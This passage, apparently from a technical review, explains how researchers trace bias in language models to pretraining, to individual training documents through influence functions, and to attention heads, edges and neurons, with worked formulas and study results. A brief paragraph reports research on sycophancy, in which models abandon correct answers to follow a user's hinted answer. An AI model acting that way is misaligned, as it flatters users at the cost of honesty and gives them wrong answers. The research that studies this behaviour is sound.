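1. **Choose two pretrained models that come to differ after fine-tuning.** They used OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. The usual instruction dataset for OLMo was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and for T5 it was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Some biases had moved in opposite directions in the two models.
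2. **Fine-tune each model on its own dataset three times.** Each run had a different random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This shows how much the results vary by luck.
3. **Swap the datasets and repeat.** OLMo now learned from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2. With two models, two datasets and three seeds, there were 12 fine-tuned models.
4. **Score every model on 32 biases.** Each test compares a neutral question with one designed to trigger the bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a model allocates 50% of a budget when asked neutrally and 60% after the question mentions a high figure, its score for anchoring is (60 − 50)/60, or about 0.17.
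5. **Group the models by their lists of 32 scores.** If pretraining matters more, models with the same pretraining should have similar lists. If the instruction data matter more, models that share a dataset should resemble one another.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, OLMo's average score was −0.20 after finetuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5's was 0.08 after Tulu-2 and 0.10 after Flan. The direction of the bias reversed when the pretrained model changed, but swapping the dataset changed each model's score by only 0.02 or 0.03.

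To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues used several measures, including the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

averaged over the models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

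| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | Scores for individual scenarios | Scenario scores, Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Pretraining explained the pattern better in every comparison. The last column checks the main experiment using six models that other developers had already fine-tuned. All the scores are low, though. On the 32 biases, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining.

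"Pretraining" here includes every other difference between OLMo and T5, such as size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text was responsible. The similar result for Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike in size and design, makes architecture a less likely explanation.

The small fine-tuning runs may also have exaggerated pretraining's role. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On the same belief test, T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, 0.10 after these reduced runs, and 0.50 in Google's fully fine-tuned version. More fine-tuning can evidently produce a much stronger bias.

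Chance also affected some biases. OLMo's score for preferring the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The experiment is also weak evidence about social bias, because its stereotyping test gave averages between −0.06 and 0.02 for all four combinations of model and data, too close to zero to trace to either source.

### When bias appears during pretraining

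In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined bias within the pretraining stage. They tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families, mainly on pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

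For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the scores rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. In a run with closely spaced checkpoints, the score on one benchmark rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps. It then changed little overall, even during post-training.

To see whether the preferences matched the training text, Yahia and colleagues measured how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

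log₂ [P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))].

If two words each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.04%, four times the chance rate, the result is log₂ 4, or 2. When the corpus favoured the stereotyped wording in a pair, the model tended to favour it too. This relationship was absent at the start of training and appeared by step 2,000.

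Changing the corpus had less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of pretraining data. On two benchmarks, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Chance complicates such comparisons. Among ten models from another family, which differed only in their random seeds, the overall score on one benchmark varied by 4 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. The benchmark has only 72 pairs about appearance, so changed preferences on a few of them can shift that score a lot.

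### Patterns and levels

The cross-tuning and sentence-pair results suggest that post-training changes bias little, while the two studies of occupations found large changes. Separating the pattern of a model's biases from the level of each one resolves much of this apparent disagreement.

Suppose a base model portrays 2% of carpenters, 20% of programmers and 60% of teachers as women. If post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14, the shares become 6%, 44% and 82%. Someone could correctly report that the stereotype survived, because the order of the jobs is the same, or that the share of women rose sharply. A score based on sentence pairs could stay flat, because a general move towards women makes a stereotyped sentence about a nurse more likely and one about a mechanic less likely, and these changes can cancel out.

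Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. That may be true of the pattern across occupations, but it is too strong for the overall share of women, which rose by almost 36 percentage points in OLMo 7B's outputs between the base and Instruct versions. A developer who wants equal numbers of men and women overall could probably get much closer in post-training. Getting a model to make carpenters and secretaries women equally often looks harder, and none of these studies tried it.

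Studies disagree more sharply about sycophancy and similar biases, in which a model gives up a correct answer because of a hint such as "I think the answer is B". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds that base models almost never follow such hints, but Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most base models do follow them in plain text. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. A base model may therefore score low on a test for these biases only because the test does not suit it.

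All the models traced here are small by current standards. The studies of gender used 7-billion-parameter models, and the largest that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion, so the results may not hold for leading commercial systems. The two studies of occupations also treated gender as binary and worked only in English. Gadhia and colleagues excluded characters labelled as neither male nor female when calculating the odds, which could affect the main result. If a base model wrote 50 men and 50 women, and a later checkpoint wrote 20 men, 50 women and 30 people of no stated gender, the odds of a woman would rise from 1 to 2.5 even though the number of women stayed the same.

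## Tracing bias to particular training examples

Checkpoints can narrow a bias down to one stage of training, but a single stage may use millions of documents. Training-data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to a given behaviour. The ideal test would be to remove one example, train the model again in exactly the same way and see how the bias changes. Testing all *n* examples this way takes *n* extra training runs, which is too expensive for a large model, so most methods estimate the result from the existing model.

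### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. Let *B* be a bias score that depends on a model's parameters, and let L(z) be the loss on training example *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. Removing *z* from *n* training examples changes *B* by about

(1/n) ∇B · H⁻¹∇L(z).

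The terms are easiest to understand from right to left:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss on *z* rises as each parameter increases. In training, every example pulls the parameters towards values that lower its own loss. By the end these pulls balance, so taking *z* away lets the parameters move in the direction that *z* was resisting.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If it rises sharply, the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a movement, which is smaller where the curve is sharper.
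- ∇B lists how fast the bias score rises as each parameter increases. The dot multiplies each parameter's movement by its effect on the score and adds up the results.
- 1/n is there because *z* is only one of the *n* examples in the average.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which is the probability that it makes an engineer in a story a woman. It learns from ten stories, two about women (x = 1) and eight about men (x = 0), with a loss of (θ − x)² for each. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.2. Let the bias score be the shortfall from an equal split, B = 0.5 − θ, which is 0.3. For a story about a man, ∇L is 2 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.4, H is 2 and ∇B is −1, so removing the story should change the bias by

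(1/10) × (−1) × (1/2) × 0.4 = −0.02.

Retraining on the other nine stories gives θ = 2/9, so the actual fall in bias is 0.022. If the removed story is about a woman, the estimated rise is 0.08 and the actual rise is 0.089.

The estimate becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. The estimates for five stories about men add up to −0.10, but retraining without all five changes θ by −0.20, to 2/5.

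In this example, H is one number. In a model with more parameters, H is a table with a row and a column for each parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 49 billion billion entries. Much of the research on influence functions is about approximating H⁻¹ without computing all of H.

### Tracing a stereotype to newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) were the first to trace a social bias to individual documents in this way, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Their bias score was WEAT, the association test for word vectors. One version measured how much more strongly science words were associated with male words, and arts words with female words, than the reverse. The other measured the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, a bias few people would object to. They used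 two collections of text, about 29,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million from the New York Times between 1987 and 2007.

For the New York Times vectors, H would have had about 86 million rows. Brunet and colleagues treated everything except the main word vectors as fixed, which splits H into a separate 200-by-200 block for each word. The bias score depends on only a few dozen words, so for each article they had to recompute only the vectors of the test words that appeared in it. These two simplifications made it practical to estimate the effect of every article in the collection.

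Brunet and colleagues could not check the estimates one article at a time, because the effect of a single article was too small to distinguish from random variation. The gender score for the New York Times was 1.14, and changing the random seed moved it by about 0.12, or 11%. The most influential article had an estimated effect of about 0.5%. They therefore removed articles in groups, taking the 100 to 10,000 with the largest estimated effects in each direction (10 to 1,000 for Wikipedia), and trained five new sets of vectors on the remaining articles.

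For each collection and each test, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining (r² of at least 0.985), although they understated the change when the bias reversed direction. The score changed significantly in 38 of 40 targeted removals but in only 2 of 36 random ones, about as many as chance would produce.

Removing 1,000 New York Times articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association between gender and science. Removing 10,000 lowered the score from 1.35 to 0.11 in vectors made with word2vec, a different method. Counting which words occur together was much worse at identifying the articles responsible for the bias. In the Wikipedia collection, removing the ten articles that influence functions ranked highest cut the gender score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten ranked highest by a counting method.

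Most of the 50 most influential New York Times articles had an obvious connection to the stereotype that associates science with men. An obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand strengthened it, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article called "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. The obituary and the list could both be accurate, so an article can contribute to a bias without being prejudiced. A few results were puzzling. For example, one events guide strengthened the stereotype even though it mentioned an astronomy evening run by a women's science group.

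Astronomy came up so often because the word is rare. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and a rare word's vector depends on so few sentences that a handful of articles can move it. WEAT averages over only eight words per list in the gender test, so moving one word's vector can change the whole score. The 1,000 articles may therefore have reversed the score while having much less effect on how the vectors represent gender and science in general. Brunet and colleagues found a similar change with a second measure of gender bias, but that measure used the same words.

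### Attribution in language models

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) tests attribution on social bias in a language model, but for whole datasets instead of documents. The method trains the model in reverse on one dataset, making it worse at predicting that text, and then measures how much worse it becomes at predicting a set of test sentences. A faster version trains the model in reverse on the test sentences once and measures the effect on each training dataset. One test set was WinoBias, which contains sentences about people's occupations with gendered pronouns.

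To check the results, the researchers retrained a model of 125 million parameters with each of eight datasets left out in turn. When the datasets were the same size, the two versions' estimates had correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 with the true effects on WinoBias, compared with 0.56 for the best older method. When the sizes differed, the correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.28, and a form of influence function did better, at 0.58. However, the true effects of the eight datasets on WinoBias hardly differed, so no dataset was mainly responsible. For toxic text, two of the eight had much larger effects than the rest.

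Most later work has come no closer to social bias than studying toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary influence functions were poor at finding the sources of toxicity. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

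Documents with high influence scores often contain many common words, which affect every prediction. *IF-GUIDE* therefore subtracts a document's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. If one document scores 5.0 for toxic text and 4.8 for harmless text, and another scores 2.0 and 0.3, the second is more likely to be a source of toxicity. The method also scores each token separately, since a toxic document is often mostly benign. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

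Another problem is that attribution usually starts from one output and tends to find training examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. Standard influence functions traced the answer to material about legal terms and tax relief. When Kowal and colleagues instead replaced ∇B with the gradient of the model's activation along a direction that represents a concept, here "evil", the method pointed to material about criminality and conspiracy theories.

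Kowal and colleagues also tested a much faster method, which scores each training example by how far its activations point in the concept's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for influence functions. When they trained a model on only the 5% of a real collection of conversations that the method rated safest, it was as capable as one trained on the whole collection and had an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked nothing like the resulting behaviour, as with mathematics problems that contained mistakes. It could in principle use a direction that represents a gender stereotype, but Kowal and colleagues tested only evil and sycophancy.

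*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids computing a gradient for every training example. The researchers take a text the model has written and train two copies of the model, one to make that text more likely and the other to make it less likely. Each training passage's score is the size of the difference between the two copies' losses on it, so losses of 3.1 and 3.4 give a score of 0.3. They tested this on facts and literary style in small models and found that influence on style was usually spread over many passages. The score would need changing for research on bias, because it ignores the direction of the difference, so a passage that strengthens a stereotype could score the same as one that weakens it.

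Other researchers trace parts of a network's internals, rather than its outputs, back to the training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for learned internal features, including one labeled "Stereotype-based demeaning character portrayals". A feature related to prejudiced content is relevant to social bias, but it is not evidence that the model treats groups differently. Among these methods for language models, only Isonuma and Titov's has been tested on an established measure of social bias.

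### Doubts about the estimates

Influence functions assume that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining may end up at a different one. Isonuma and Titov cite several studies that found influence estimates unstable in deep networks. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

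The scores can still identify examples that affect what a model learns. Dai and colleagues studied how small language models learn 15 grammatical patterns, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. After retraining, accuracy on every pattern fell more than it did when they removed similar sentences chosen at random, and this held in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

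This check required about 250 training runs, counting the comparison groups, which was feasible because the models had only 67 million parameters. Even a few such checks on the larger OLMo 3 model would take an enormous amount of computing, since each would repeat weeks of training. Checking by unlearning takes less computing, but Matlin and colleagues warn that behaviour a model has apparently unlearned can return after training on unrelated facts.

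Different methods also disagree about which examples matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models and five tasks, none of them about social bias. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. For methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between those based on shared words and those based on similarity.

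Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to find out which methods were right, and the methods may measure different kinds of influence. But the choice of method could determine which documents an investigator blames for a bias. They point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that gives the answer they want.

Outsiders can rarely use these methods on a commercial model, because the methods require the training data and usually the weights. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that a substitute model trained on the same data can give useful estimates if it has the same general architecture as the original. Substitutes with a different architecture failed, and companies often disclose neither the architecture nor the data.

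### When no example is to blame

Attribution works best when a few examples have large effects. Suppose the model in the earlier example had learned from 10 million stories instead of ten, with the same proportions of men and women. Removing one story about a man would then change the bias by 0.00000002. All 8 million stories about men would have the same score, so a list of the most influential ones would be arbitrary. A developer would have to delete 6 million of them to reach an equal split.

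Removing one example at a time can miss the cause. If the model always chose the more common gender, removing any one of the original ten stories would change nothing, because most of the rest would still be about men. Each story would appear to have no influence, although together they determine the answer. This is one reason researchers apply influence functions to probabilities and other scores that change smoothly.

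Most biases in large language models may be more like the case of the 10 million stories than the New York Times case, where a few rare words had an outsized effect. Yahia and colleagues linked models' stereotypes to word patterns across the whole corpus. They also found that models trained without particular sources had broadly similar patterns of bias. If one source were mainly responsible, removing it should have greatly reduced the bias.

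Mixing sources also had no consistent effect. On one benchmark, models chose the stereotyped sentence 61.0% of the time after training on one corpus and 61.9% after training on another, but 63.5% after training on a mixture with three quarters from the second. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on a different benchmark by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since Yahia and colleagues compared one model per mixture.

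The examples that support a bias may also look irrelevant. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns, and for 14 of them, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. If social bias works similarly, much of the support for the idea that nurses are women could come from sentences that do not mention nurses. A word count like the one for OLMo 3's fine-tuning data could not detect those sentences.

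Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be used to find general properties of data that developers can test, instead of just ranking documents. The study of Stable Diffusion found such a property, in how captions mention gender, without using attribution. Developers could act on it even though no single caption has a noticeable effect.

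## Locating bias in attention heads, neurons and connections

Even when no training document caused a bias, some components of the finished network must produce the biased answer. Localisation is the search for those components. Researchers change a component's activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. If developers could find the right components, they might be able to repair a bias without retraining the model.

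### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis separates direct effects from indirect ones. In Judea Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley admissions, for example, the choice of department is a mediator because sex can affect admission through it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to bias in language models by treating attention heads and neurons as mediators between the prompt and the next word.

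Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find out how much of it passes through one component, a researcher takes four steps:

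1. Run the nurse sentence and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".
2. Run the man sentence and save the component's activation.
3. Run the nurse sentence again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one. Everything after it in the network responds as usual.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from the first run.

If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the component's indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. In the reverse experiment, the model processes the "man" sentence while the component is held at its value for "nurse". This gives the direct effect, which is the part of the change that does not pass through that component.

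Researchers now usually call the third step activation patching. They often prefer it to setting an activation to zero because, as *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (Prakash and Lee, 2024) explains, a zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, whereas an activation copied from a real sentence is one the network could have produced.

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and patched in activations from the version with "he". Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six heads their search picked were in two of the middle layers.

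Neurons had the largest effects at the start of the network, in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is less informative than the result for heads, because the researchers patched neurons only at the position of the job title. The network has barely processed the word that early, so copying enough activations from "man" comes close to replacing the job title with "man" in the prompt.

The effects clearly came from training, since replacing job titles had a total effect of 112 in GPT-2 Small and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights. It is less clear that the heads and neurons carry a stereotype. A model ought to switch to "he" when a sentence is about a man, so the method finds components that carry information about gender, including information needed to choose the right pronoun. Switching off such a component could make the model fairer about nurses but worse at choosing pronouns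 for "man" and "actress".

### Scoring every connection at once

Patching components one at a time is slow. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, between the components of GPT-2 Small and 542,257 in Llama-2 7B. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each of them from just two ordinary runs, one for each version of the sentence, and one backward pass, which works out how fast the bias score changes with each activation. For each edge,

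estimated effect = |slope of the bias score × (activation in the original sentence − activation in the altered one)|.

If an edge carries 2.0 in one sentence and 1.5 in the other, and the bias score rises by 0.04 for each unit, the estimate is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. The method assumes the score changes linearly, so it is less reliable when the two activations are far apart.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used this method to study nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They compared prompts such as "Afghan people are so" with "Emirati people are so", choosing Emiratis because they had seen no bias about them in the models' outputs. When they removed edges in order of rank, the bias score fell by more than 90% after 40% of the edges were gone in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and after 60% were gone in GPT-2 Large.

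They conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but 40% of the edges is more than a few. Their score was only the total probability of positive (or male) words among the ten most likely next words, so a model that no longer produced sensible words would also score low.

The researchers then patched only the top 400, 1,000 and 3,000 edges in the three models, respectively. They also tested the patched models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on picking out names in a text.

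| Model and type of prompt | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2, "Afghan people are so" | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
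| Llama-2, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

Chandna and colleagues see a basic trade-off between removing bias and preserving other abilities, but the results in the table are less regular. GPT-2 Small's other abilities declined sharply as its bias fell, while Llama-2's barely declined on one type of prompt. In GPT-2 Large, patching increased the bias on one prompt wording and removed most of it on another.

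Prama and colleagues applied the same method to "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue "We are so" more positively than "They are so". They used 660 prompts that first gave the model an identity, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and scored the likely next words with a list of how happy people find each word. They also patched equal numbers of randomly chosen edges. These are the results for 1% of the edges:

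| Model | Fall in bias, top-ranked edges | Fall in bias, random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top-ranked edges therefore mattered more than random ones, but they did not account for most of the bias. Prama and colleagues claim that the bias is highly concentrated, partly because the estimated scores fell by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small after they removed the top 5% of edges. But patching those edges lowered the measured bias by only 5.7%. When they kept only the top 30 edges, the bias score for "us" prompts differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, depending on the model.

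Patching also severely damaged Llama-2's general language ability. With 1% of its edges patched, the model was 64% worse at choosing sensible endings for short passages. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, rose by more than 6,000, when even a small working Llama model scores about 12. Patching random edges did as much harm, making Llama-2 66% worse at choosing endings and raising its perplexity by about 8,000. The damage therefore seems to come from patching more than 5,000 edges at once, whichever they are, although Prama and colleagues conclude that the edges behind the bias also support general language ability.

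### Scoring neurons

Integrated gradients, another shortcut, avoids the assumption of a straight line. It raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value, *a*, and averages the slope of the bias score, *B*, along the way:

contribution = a × ∫₀¹ B′(αa) dα.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and the bias score is the square of that activation. Raising the activation from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the score. The slope at 2 is 4, so multiplying it by the activation would give 8, twice the true effect. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, and multiplying that by the activation gives the correct effect, 4.

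*Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They looked for biased neurons among the inputs to the last layer, which turns activations into word probabilities, because changes to earlier neurons might fade on the way to the output. Their "forward" method has the model complete sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and measures bias as 1 divided by the entropy of the answer. The score is 1 if "male" and "female" are equally likely (an entropy of 1 bit) and 2.1 if their probabilities are 90% and 10% (0.47 bits). Their "backward" method looks for neurons that make the model choose different descriptions for different groups. With both methods, they then fixed the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

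The backward method nearly removed the bias on a test in which the model fills in a missing pronoun. Llama-3.1 chose the stereotyped pronoun over the other one 62.6% of the time before the method was applied and 50.5% afterwards. On BBQ, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 54.5% to 74.5%, while its accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell only from 91.2% to 89.0%. Lin and colleagues chose the neurons with one set of sentences and tested the result on others, so they did not simply optimise the test score.

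They also changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons 50 times for each of four kinds of bias. The forward method reduced Llama-3.1's bias more than the random changes did. It also preserved the model's preference for meaningful sentences better, except on stereotypes about professions, where it did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, but it doesn't show that bias is located mainly in the last layer, since the random neurons came from that layer too.

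An older form of integrated gradients did worse in the same tests. On Llama-3.2, it made the two pronouns almost equally likely, at 43.2% and 43.4%, but the model then chose another word 13.4% of the time, which it had never done before.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) adapted that older method to questions in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The method assigns each neuron a share of the gap between the more and less stereotyped answers, for example between "women" and "men" in "[blank] are always too sensitive about things". Gamboa, Feng and Lee set the neurons with the largest shares to zero, then measured bias on BBQ and accuracy on general knowledge questions.

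| Model | Bias score before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell by 85%, but the model also lost the most accuracy. A model that picked between the two people at random would have a BBQ bias score of zero, so Llama's score could have fallen partly because it was guessing more. Any two languages shared 7% to 31% of their high-scoring neurons, so a repair made in English might not work in Filipino.

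Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, use a simpler method that doesn't use gradients. They run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought", and record how much each neuron's average activation changes. They tested Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Salamandra 2B, a model trained on a lot of Spanish text.

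Setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others, because the score measures the size of the difference in activation between groups but not its direction. If one neuron's activation is 0.8 for "Christian" and 0.5 for "Muslim", and another's is 0.5 and 0.8, both score 0.3, although one may push towards the stereotype and the other against it. Martra and colleagues contrast this with the work of Voria and colleagues, who studied older BERT models and selected only neurons that pushed towards a stereotype. Switching off one to three of these neurons for each stereotype consistently weakened it.

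After Martra and colleagues removed neurons from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it kept 99.5% of its performance on average, which they take as evidence that bias and general ability use separate circuits. But they removed at most 40 of about 130,000 neurons, and their plan lists full ability tests only for removals of 5 and 20. Removing the same number of neurons at random might do as little harm. Also, a neuron that responds differently to "Christian" and "Muslim" may represent the difference in the words' meanings rather than a bias.

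### Which layers matter, and for how long

These studies disagree about where in a network bias is found. Two of them used edge attribution patching on the same three models and found different layers:

| Model (layers numbered from 0) | Nationality and gender, Chandna and colleagues | "Us versus them", Prama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (0–11) | 2–6 | Peak at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large (0–35) | 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | Peak near 25 |
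| Llama-2 7B (0–31) | 0–11, 30 and 31 | 16–23 |

Part of the explanation may be that different biases depend on different parts of a network. Chandna and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top edges for nationality bias and the top edges for gender bias. Gamboa and colleagues found most of Llama-3.1's bias neurons in its last two layers, but neurons for disability bias were more common in early layers than neurons for other biases.

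The layer where bias appears strongest also depends on what is measured. When Martra and colleagues measured each neuron's finished output, the signal was strongest in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias. When they measured at two earlier points in the same calculation, the signal was spread over more layers and often peaked in the middle of the network. The numbers inside a network also tend to grow from layer to layer, so a large difference in the last layer may partly reflect that growth. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, therefore compares each head only with others in its own layer.

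Even within one model, the location of bias can depend on the prompt's wording. Chandna and colleagues found that "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" shared few top edges, although they mean nearly the same thing. The two gender prompts, about a doctor's mistake and a doctor's miracle, shared many more.

Fine-tuning also changed the top edges, even when the training text was the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after this training. GPT-2 Small kept about 90% of them, Llama-3 kept about half, and Llama-2 kept only 2% of those for "us" prompts. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its original top edges, so a model can become less biased without much change in where the method locates the bias.

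These figures may exaggerate how much the networks changed. The top 300 edges are only 0.06% of those in Llama-2, and if thousands of others have nearly the same score, a small change could reorder the list. Llama-3's results suggest that this happened, because after the training against bias it kept none of its top edges for "us" prompts but 84% of those for "us" and "them" prompts combined. Whatever the cause, a developer who fine-tunes a model can't assume that an old list of edges is still correct.

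### Alam's audit of a head score

Alam's paper is an audit of DiffHeads, a method that Han and colleagues published in 2026 for finding and removing biased attention heads. Alam tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method has five steps:

1. Give the model a role and ask it to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Ask for a direct answer in one version and step-by-step reasoning in the other.
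2. Label an answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines.
3. Score each head by how strongly its output points in a reference direction calculated from the answer itself. Average the scores separately for unfair and fair answers.
4. Select the heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones. Alam compared the top 20 on each list, which left ten heads for each model.
5. Switch off those heads.

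Qwen and Llama both showed the difference in behaviour that the method starts from. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when it answered directly and 22.5% of the time when it reasoned first. For Llama, the figures were 77.8% and 16.7%.

Alam then considered whether the heads might be related to short answers instead of unfair ones, since picking a group takes a few words while declining usually involves an explanation. Alam scored the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.95 for Qwen and −0.77 for Llama. Nine of Qwen's ten top heads for unfairness were also among the ten most strongly associated with short answers. Four further checks agreed, so the method appeared to have found heads for brevity.

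All this evidence was correlational, because the original data contained few short fair answers or long unfair ones. Alam therefore put the same 60 questions to Qwen with two more prompts, one asking for a single short sentence and the other for a detailed explanation, and kept the same ten heads.

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
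| Direct answer | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

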